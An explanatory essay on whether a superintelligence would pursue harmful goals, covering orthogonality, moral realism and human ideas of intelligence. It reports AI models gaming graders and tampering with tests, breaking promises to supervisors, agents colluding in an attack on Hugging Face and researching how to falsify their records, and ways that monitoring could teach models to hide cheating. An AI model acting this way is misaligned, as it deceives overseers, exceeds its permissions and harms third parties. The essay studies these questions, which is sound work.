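Engineers who want an honest repair can try to raise the weight *w*, or they can improve the test so that tampering with it scores less than 0.90. A better test helps until the agent finds another plan that the grader overrates. Raising the weight doesn't help if the user can judge only by appearances and the agent hides its tampering well enough that the user gives the result 0.95. The honest repair then totals 0.90 + 0.95*w* and tampering totals 1.00 + 0.95*w*, so tampering scores 0.10 higher however large *w* is. Extra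 intelligence makes this worse, since a cleverer agent is better at hiding what it did.

Real models have no single number that engineers could look up and adjust. The example shows only that a machine can understand what someone wants without doing it. How often that happens depends on training, and there is now a good deal of evidence about this.

### What have language models changed?

Much of the older argument was about how hard it is to say what we want. Yudkowsky's early essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body into the air. If you add that the building mustn't explode, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There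 is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

A person can now describe that fire to a language model and ask for help, and the model will not suggest blowing up the building. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett claimed that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to make AI safe. His argument concerned a task he placed between understanding human values and caring about them, which is to produce something that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones, in a form that engineers can consult and use. He did not say that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cared about them.

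Barnett quotes several MIRI writers who had treated this task as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on its way to doing the task about as well as an ordinary person. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer, and it generally did what people intended even when they worded their request badly.

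In 2010 Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to a remark that controlling the earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Language models could understand English sentences years before any machine could control the earth. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect this, and it weakens his point about the order of events. Developers today shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what people mean by honesty or harm, so they aren't writing goals for a machine that can't yet read them. In the worked example, it is as if the engineers had an easy and fairly accurate way to fill in the user's column before they had to decide how the agent should rank its plans.

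Shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book that learning human concepts early also makes AI models more likely to develop human-like motives. He points out that natural selection could never have made our ancestors care about inclusive genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. AI developers are better placed because their models have the concept of honesty from early on. Carlsmith also thinks it matters that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that people who worry about AI often treat every bad incident as evidence but learn nothing from the good cases.

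Yudkowsky has rejected this use of his essay. His point was how much information has to go into a machine's goals. In a note he added in May 2024, he says the essay was never about what a superintelligence could understand or predict, and that the Outcome Pump isn't even an AI. Soares has likewise said that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing what to point it at is the smaller part. Barnett reasonably reads the older texts as presenting both parts as difficult, but he says himself that MIRI's current arguments matter far more. He and his opponents agree on the point that matters for the comprehension version of the objection, which is that a machine can know what we value without valuing it.

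Another reply applies the old worry about molecular smiley faces to language models. If a language model judges outcomes, a powerful machine searching for the highest score may find a bizarre outcome that the model overrates. Carlsmith accepts this worry for machines that pursue long-term goals with great force, and recommends that nobody build them. He would prefer AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks such AIs could have somewhat strange motives and still be safe. He compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use. Even so, he says that relying on strange motives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power over people "seems extremely dangerous".

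Language models have strengthened the objection more than the older replies to it suggest. They have made it very hard to deny that a superintelligence would understand what we meant, and they have given engineers a plausible way to turn that understanding into good behaviour. But engineers still have to make this work, and in some well-documented cases they have failed to.

### Systems that understood and did otherwise

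Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, is much older than language models. In an early case, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. That AI didn't understand what a race was, so an objector could fairly blame its stupidity. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases in which this explanation no longer works. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, had been giving OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks. One task was to write a fast program, whose output the scoring system would compare with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

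After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so confusion may explain part of the behaviour.

METR also tried telling o3 more clearly what it should do. On one task, with 20 runs for each version of the prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original wording and with "Please do not cheat" added. The figure was 70% when METR asked it not to reward hack, 70% when the prompt said that researchers would use the results to fight Alzheimer's disease, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, too few to show that the last request backfired. But if o3 had been cheating because it didn't know what METR wanted,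 these instructions should have cut the figure sharply.

Cheating was rare across most of METR's tasks. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs in one large set, but more than 43 times as often in another set, where it could see the whole scoring program. Cheating also varied between models, even though all of them could understand an instruction not to cheat. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate check of five models in four scenarios, found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7.

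A sceptic might say that asking o3 about its plan afterwards proves little, because a model can answer a question correctly without having used that knowledge when it acted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, avoids this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

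Each copy then explicitly promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and faced a task that it could complete only with that tool. The researchers ran this test on versions of o3 from different stages of training. With an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24% of the time. With the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

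In both conditions, the late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted and the opposite of what it thought the leadership wanted. Even the copy that kept its promises went against what it had learned its developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in choices of no moral importance, such as between two equivalent ways to write a loop in a program. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed little.

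This is close to the agent in the worked example, which knows both scores and ranks its plans mainly by one of them. It is also a problem for Loosemore's argument, because o3 is a neural network with a good grasp of context, and its training had made it more sensitive to the grader without making it less able to understand anyone else. However, the versions of o3 in this study had received no safety training, so the results show what training for ability alone can produce, not how OpenAI's released model would behave. Safety training is meant to supply the missing weight, but the researchers warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, that it may be hard to tell whether the training has succeeded. A model may keep its promises only because it infers that someone is grading it for honesty.

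The most serious case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. According to the investigators, the agents realized their actions were unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat the test and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

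That last motive doesn't fit the worked example, where the agent cares only about its own score. Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks for the sake of the group. They also believed that OpenAI's scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR could tell, it had no such check. A more intelligent agent might have avoided that mistake and seen that much of the effort was pointless. But the agents already knew that the attack was wrong, so they didn't need greater intelligence to recognize that.

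The investigators had six days at OpenAI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Because of this, and because their data was missing a small part of the activity, their counts are less certain than those from a controlled experiment. But the finding that agents recognized the wrongdoing and joined in anyway comes from the agents' own recorded reasoning.

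### Why didn't the engineers prevent it?

People who make the competent-designer version of the objection expect engineers to fix faults like these before release, and engineers do have reason to. But METR noted in 2025 that reward hacking persisted in models from several companies even though it annoys customers and costs developers money. The Hugging Face attack is even harder to reconcile with the objection, because the harm to another company came from the testing itself.

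OpenAI also had some warning. Joseph Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that its models had been misusing an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in early July alerted the company. OpenAI then withdrew the access the models had gained, fixed the weaknesses they had used, and continued training. Within days, agents had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero works for MIRI, which has argued for years that developers can't control such systems, but his account draws on OpenAI's own presentation at a security conference.

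The engineers fixed the faults they knew about, as LeCun said they would, and the agents found others, so these failures don't show that the engineers were stupid. Rogero reports general agreement that tests which are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking. Inoculation prompting has also had some success. Developers tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so that when it does so it isn't learning to disobey. Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Two of the studies that Rogero cites found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third found that they cheat less.

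The most natural remedy is to punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but this can make the problem harder to see. Developers who do this discourage cheating while also rewarding any cheating that the monitor misses. METR warned that this could produce "only a facsimile of alignment". Engineers usually learn from faults they can see, so someone who trusts skilled engineers to correct their mistakes has to explain how they would notice this one if the model had learned to hide it.

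### How far is this from a catastrophe?

A model that rewrites a test is a long way from a machine that destroys the world. METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)". The models described their tricks openly, and their programs usually failed in obvious ways. To bring about the paperclip scenario, a machine would also need goals that reach far beyond its task, the ability to overpower people trying to stop it, and enough patience to hide its intentions until it could. Anyone who counts the failures as evidence should also count the runs without cheating, which made up most of METR's larger set of tasks.

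Carlsmith adds that AIs that have deceived people or resisted shutdown were mostly pursuing aims a human can recognize, such as completing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The Hugging Face agents seem to fit this pattern, since passing a test and helping one's peers are familiar aims. But they still attacked a company, so familiar aims don't guarantee safety.

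Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes a much darker view of that incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier hacks involved single agents editing tests or looking up answers. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects, and some researched how to falsify records of their actions. Cotra thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that this could plausibly grow into a takeover.

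Cotra is speaking for herself, not for METR, and her estimate is a judgment about where a rapid trend is heading. The investigators didn't measure this, and couldn't have, because the terms they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

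## Would a sufficiently intelligent mind see that its goal is not worth pursuing?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that what they were doing was wrong, but continued. Someone making the worth version of the objection can reply that those agents weren't intelligent enough, and that a superintelligence would stop wanting a goal once it saw that the goal was worthless or wrong. The behaviour of today's models can't settle a claim about far more intelligent minds, so this part of the dispute is mostly philosophical and depends on whether goal independence is true.

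### What exactly does Bostrom claim?

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. His thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The words "more or less" allow for a few odd cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need some processing power for a goal to guide its decisions, and so to count as its own. And a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't help the objector, because wanting paperclips is a simple goal that doesn't concern the agent's own intelligence.

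The quickest defence of the thesis relies on Hume's view that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about morality without being motivated to act on any of them. But many philosophers think he was wrong, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could still be true. Beliefs might motivate to some degree but be outweighed by a strong enough desire, as when a smoker believes she should quit, feels some motivation to do so, and smokes anyway. Or some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a mind could become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Or engineers might build a machine that has nothing we would recognize as beliefs or desires but is very good at bringing about a particular outcome.

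Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as anyone would, except when it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that he will suffer just as much when Tuesday comes. Parfit considered this preference irrational, which seems right. But the man has made no mistake about the facts, and he may be excellent at planning, for example at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. A paperclip maximiser might be irrational in the same way without being any worse at the prediction and planning that make it dangerous.

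Arbital gives a more intuitive argument. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we wouldn't forget to eat or stop doing useful research. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problems, so if we could solve them for money, it could solve them too.

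Arbital acknowledges a possible gap in this argument. People paid to make paperclips never have to believe that paperclips matter. If a machine could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless it was, that limitation might make it less capable than those people. Goal independence requires that the machine can examine its goal clearly and still pursue it. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes imaginary aliens who value having a prime number of stones in their nests. They aren't confused about any fact, so it is hard to say what they could discover by becoming more intelligent that would make them stop valuing this.

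### What would have to be impossible?

The longest defence of the thesis is *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less capable won't stay capable, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

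Armstrong asks what someone who denies this has to believe. If the forbidden goal is making paperclips, they must believe that no effective algorithm for pursuing it could exist in the real world. They must believe that a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no system of rewards or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. Since a society can itself act like an agent, they must also believe that a rich and highly motivated society that decided to fill the world with paperclips would fail. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature.

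His best argument is probably the one about Oracles. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world, and does so accurately. Suppose engineers connect one to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The weaker AI asks what each possible action would lead to, and takes the one that the Oracle predicts will produce the most paperclips. The combined system is superintelligent and pursues paperclips, even though nobody had to give a superintelligence that goal. An objector who says the Oracle would refuse to help is assuming that it cares about something besides answering questions, and has to explain why every machine that is good enough at prediction would come to care about that.

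The main complaint about Armstrong's paper is that it argues against too strong a claim. He mostly disputes "convergence", the claim that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But someone can accept that a determined society could build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser given a million years, and still expect nearly all the superintelligences people build to have decent goals. For instance, developers might want them to, or imitating human minds might be the easiest way to build a general intelligence.

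The complaint is fair, but Armstrong is more careful than it suggests. He says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for AIs we could build, and that they have less force against the milder claim that some goals are out of reach. In a note on an online version of *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who assume that a smart AI "would figure out the right morality" to argue for that assumption. Moral realists have such an argument.

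### The moral realist's case

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can defend the worth version of the objection with three premises: there are moral truths, including that killing people to make paperclips is wrong; a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths; and any mind that discovered them would be motivated to act on them. If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would realise that its goal was wrong and abandon it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out a similar argument and rejects it.

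The objection is stronger than its nickname suggests. A machine able to take over the world would have to be good at reasoning in general, including about things it can't observe, such as calculus or the fact that no bachelor is married. It would be strange if that ability failed only on morality. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show that a superintelligence would be one, just as being able to imagine a genius who understands everything except evolution doesn't lead anyone to expect a superintelligence with that gap. People have also reasoned their way out of some of the prejudices and feelings of disgust that evolution gave them.

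History offers some weak support for the objection. Dung's plain-language summary of his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* opens with Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Neither set of examples is a random sample, and both include only humans.

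Critics can reject any of the case's premises. Moral anti-realists reject the first, because they deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Häggström is highly sceptical of moral realism but treats the question as open. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of those who specialize in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26% towards anti-realism.

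A realist can also doubt that intelligence would discover the moral truths. The man who ignores future Tuesdays has consistent preferences and no false beliefs, so thinking harder about the facts needn't change him. Reasoning is good at removing contradictions, but many sets of values may contain none, and a mind that starts out wanting paperclips may settle on one in which humans don't matter. Mathematics is different, because a false theorem contradicts something we can prove, while nobody has found a contradiction in wanting paperclips. Realists can answer that good reasoners also grasp new truths, as we do when we see that indifference to future Tuesdays is crazy. They then need to show that this insight comes with skill at prediction and planning, which Bostrom doubts.

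The most contested premise is that moral knowledge motivates, a view philosophers call internalism. In its strong form, it means that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be motivated to do it. About 41% of the specialists in the survey accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% towards the opposing view, externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both views (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also say that moral judgment motivates only people who are psychologically normal or rational, or that other motives can outweigh it. In either case, a paperclip maximiser could judge that its goal is not worth pursuing and still pursue it.

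Dung then grants strong internalism and argues that it still doesn't help. He considers the amoralist, someone who could be a professor of ethics, gives excellent moral advice, and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because he uses words like "wrong" without really meaning them. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists would say it had never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

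Dung's reply works against anyone who thinks that the meaning of moral words guarantees good behaviour. It works less well against the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence, including studies of the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If they do, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Dung answers, much as Bensinger does with the genie, that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as caring about morality. But Railton suggests only that morality might develop by default, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, and the distinction between ability and motive doesn't settle whether morality would develop that way.

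Even if the realist's premises are all true, they don't guarantee that people would survive. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally, a perfectly moral machine would have reason to convert all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near the best design. Bostrom suggested letting the machine have almost the whole accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. So anyone who finds the realist's case reassuring is also assuming that the moral truth favours keeping us alive.

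### Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that AI could become superintelligent and escape our control, and they accept goal independence, but they think the first claim is about general intelligence, the human kind but much more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which can go with any goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion that AI threatens our existence doesn't follow. They don't argue directly that a superintelligence would be good.

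They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. They say the argument fails if that meaning is general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, and a machine with more of the same intelligence should be able to as well. Instrumental intelligence seems too narrow to be a threat. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and work out that it could win more often if it had more electricity or no living opponents.

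Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine with the general's breadth of view could also ask whether its own goal was worth having. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI assume it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

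Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and that the machine could have all of these thoughts. It can consider a thought without concluding that it is true, and more intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For example, the machine might consider the thought that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means bad by the machine's own standard, this is false for a machine that cares only about winning at Go, provided the killing doesn't change how many games it wins. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and still have no reason to care.

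A paperclip maximiser reflecting on its final goal has no reason to switch to protecting ecosystems, just as the program-repairing agent had no reason to make itself care about the user. Changing its goal would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Arbital compares this with offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die.

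In exceptional cases, an AI's current goal can give it a reason to change that goal. Häggström imagines that a far more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

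Müller and Cannon's example of the general doesn't quite support their argument. She gives up a battle to help win the war, so she is changing her means. If she asked whether the war itself was worth winning, she would have to judge it by something else she cared about, such as her soldiers' lives or her country's future. A machine with only one final goal, like the one in Pinker's dam example, has nothing else to judge it by.

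Dung gives a different explanation for why people revise their goals and a superintelligence might not. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This explanation is less convincing, since people have starved themselves to death for a cause.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never really been its final goal. This assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which the moral realist denies, and Häggström concedes that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it". He has shown that the argument for AI risk can use a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout, but he hasn't refuted the realist.

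Müller and Cannon could insist that a mind without moral insight isn't generally intelligent. That may well fit the ordinary idea of intelligence, but the label makes little practical difference. As Arbital points out, a machine that can build a shell of solar collectors around a star is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. Müller and Cannon also accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

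### Possible, likely or dangerous?

Goal independence supports only the claim that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, not that training is likely to produce something like it or that it would be dangerous. This is enough to answer someone like Morari (2026), who calls the paperclip maximiser "a logical contradiction" in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*. Bostrom, Armstrong and Häggström give good reasons to think there is no contradiction, although a convinced moral realist can still resist their arguments.

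Showing that such a machine is possible tells us almost nothing about how likely it is. Goal independence would be true whether 999 of every 1,000 superintelligences that companies might realistically build turned out to be kind or only one did. The name "orthogonality thesis" can be confusing because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Developers don't choose goals at random, but readers misled by the name can easily assume that an AI's goals will be a random draw from all conceivable goals and conclude that, since very few of those leave room for people, the AI will almost certainly be hostile.

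In 2012, Bostrom predicted that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering that doesn't follow from his thesis, and it looks less secure now that developers start with models that have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a middle position, that an AI reflecting on and revising its goals might settle on one of several sets of goals, some good for us and some terrible. Engineers would then have to give the AI initial goals close enough to a good set. If goal independence holds, the AI could instead settle on almost any goals. If the moral realist is right, it can settle on only one set.

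Dung argues that reinforcement learning already shows something like goal independence, because developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at getting it. Even large, sophisticated models can learn to pursue something as trivial as a video game score. He leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from any reward, or only from certain kinds. If only certain kinds work, a superintelligence's abilities would place some limits on its goals.

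Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that goal independence doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human values together with human knowledge. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, its answer will involve machines and materials. Heylighen says the model would never suggest using human flesh, even if it knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible next step.

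Heylighen also argues that a machine devoted to a single goal couldn't be very intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to check against a goal. He says models avoid this problem because the many values they have absorbed determine what is relevant.

His account of why models usually behave well is plausible, and it gives us good reason to doubt that a typical model would become a paperclip maximiser. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who claims only that such a mind could exist. Models also go through further training after they learn from text. The late version of o3 had been trained on as much human writing as the earlier one, but further training had made it side more with its grader.

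The argument about large numbers also proves less than Heylighen wants it to. There are more possible games of chess than particles in the universe, yet chess programs beat every human player because they are good at selecting which moves to examine. Their criteria for relevance come from what helps to win games and include no human ethics. Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximize a single measure would "invite the kind of nightmare scenarios" found in the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

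Goal independence alone does not make a machine dangerous. A weak machine that wants to count grains of sand poses little threat, but in a powerful one even a modest goal might be less safe than it sounds. Bostrom describes an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. Dung, who defends goal independence, says the risk of catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is likely to arrive and is very difficult to equip with harmless goals, but he calls both of these "strong assumptions".

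### Would harming us be stupid?

The self-interest version of the objection is compatible with goal independence, so it needs a separate answer. Whether killing people would be bad planning depends on the machine's goals and whether it still needs people to achieve them.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour: self-interest, a lasting benevolent disposition, and coming to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none is likely to be enough unless people deliberately design the machine that way.

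Bostrom explains why self-interest wouldn't reliably keep a machine cooperative, using the example of one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. While people run the power stations, it gets more digits by cooperating with them. If it later expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though neither its goal nor its intelligence would have changed. So years of good behaviour from a machine that depends on us are weak evidence of how it would behave if it no longer needed us.

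An economist might reply that even a vastly superior machine would gain by trading with us, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 paperclips or carry out 50 repairs, while a person can make one paperclip or carry out one repair. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up two paperclips for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. Both sides therefore gain if the machine gives the person between one and two paperclips for each repair.

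The numbers are invented, but the principle is sound, and it explains why very unequal partners often trade. But the principle doesn't show that the person is safe. An hour of the person's work is worth at most two paperclips to the machine, so if the land, food and energy that keep the person alive for that hour could produce ten paperclips, the machine would do better to take them.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum post about jobs, makes a related point with horses. We still keep some, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *Comparative advantage and AI*, from another forum, includes a more hopeful argument that difficulty in coordinating usually prevents trade, not a difference in power. We don't bargain with mosquitoes because we can't communicate with them, and a superintelligence could certainly communicate with us. The reply is that people may soon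 be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if mosquitoes could make deals.

Self-interest could still protect us if it led the machine to change its goals. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its word. If others can inspect its goals, it may gain by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal. It would then have a reason to keep its promises even after it stopped needing us. But we would have to make the bargain while we still had something to offer, and we would need a reliable way to check that the machine's goals had changed.

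## Why does the scenario sound like a contradiction?

The arguments about moral realism and self-interest concern whether the objection is right. Many people who raise it have probably never considered those arguments and simply feel that a brilliant machine with an idiotic goal makes no sense. Psychologists have found several habits of thought that could produce this feeling. But no researcher seems to have told people the paperclip story, asked whether they find it contradictory, and checked which habit predicts their answers. The explanations below are therefore only candidates, and some are much better supported than others.

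### What do people mean by "intelligent" and "stupid"?

The objector and Bostrom may be using the word "intelligence" differently. Bostrom means skill at finding means to an end. If the everyday word also implies good judgment about ends, then the scenario is a contradiction in ordinary English, whether or not such a machine could exist.

In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985), the psychologist Robert Sternberg studied what people mean by such words. He asked people to list things that an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person does. Thirty adults from New Haven, Connecticut, then rated 156 of these behaviours for how typical they were of each ideal. Their ratings for intelligence and wisdom had a correlation of 0.75, so they usually thought that behaviour typical of an intelligent person was typical of a wise one too. The correlation was only 0.42 among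 philosophy professors, but they rated a different list, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable.

In another experiment, 40 New Haven adults read 54 short letters of recommendation for imaginary people. Their ratings of these people's intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.94. But Sternberg had built the letters from the lists of ideal behaviour, so nobody had to rate a brilliant person with a dreadful goal.

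Sternberg found that people credit a wise person with much the same reasoning ability as an intelligent one, but also with fairness, concern for others and a willingness to listen. Some of these qualities are also part of what people mean by "intelligent". Sternberg (1980), *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, describes an earlier project that began by asking people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station to list intelligent behaviours. When laypeople rated such behaviours, one of the three main groups that emerged was social competence, which included accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes. So ordinary usage partly includes good judgment about ends, at least among small groups of Americans forty years ago. Bostrom's 2003 definition of "superintelligence" also included wisdom, so an objector who understands the word that way isn't misreading him.

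People also have a word, "rational", for something close to Bostrom's narrower idea. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) compared what people mean by "rational" and "reasonable". Participants described both kinds of person as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but they linked "rational" with logic and getting the most of what you want, and "reasonable" with honesty, kindness and fairness. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 303 participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate and 84 did not. For a rational person, they split almost evenly, 190 to 197.

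Participants also tended to want a rational agent acting for them and a reasonable one acting for the other side, so they seem to know that clear thinking can serve selfish ends. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) found the same distinction in studies with 2,130 English speakers and 697 Mandarin speakers. Objectors therefore probably have the idea of cold, effective reasoning. The word "superintelligent" may not bring it to mind, but none of these studies tested that word.

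The word "stupid" may also cause trouble. In *What is stupid?*, Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs (2015) collected stories from blogs, news sites, forums and students' daily reports in which someone called an action stupid. They had 154 undergraduates, all native Hungarian speakers, each read some of 180 stories. The students said whether they would call the action stupid and which of 30 psychological causes might explain it, and they agreed closely with one another.

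The stupid actions fell into three groups. About half involved confident ignorance, as when burglars who meant to steal mobile phones took GPS devices instead and left them switched on, so the police could track them. A third of them involved absent-mindedness or a lack of practical sense, like putting too much air in a car's tyres. The rest involved a lack of control, like cancelling on a good friend to keep playing video games.

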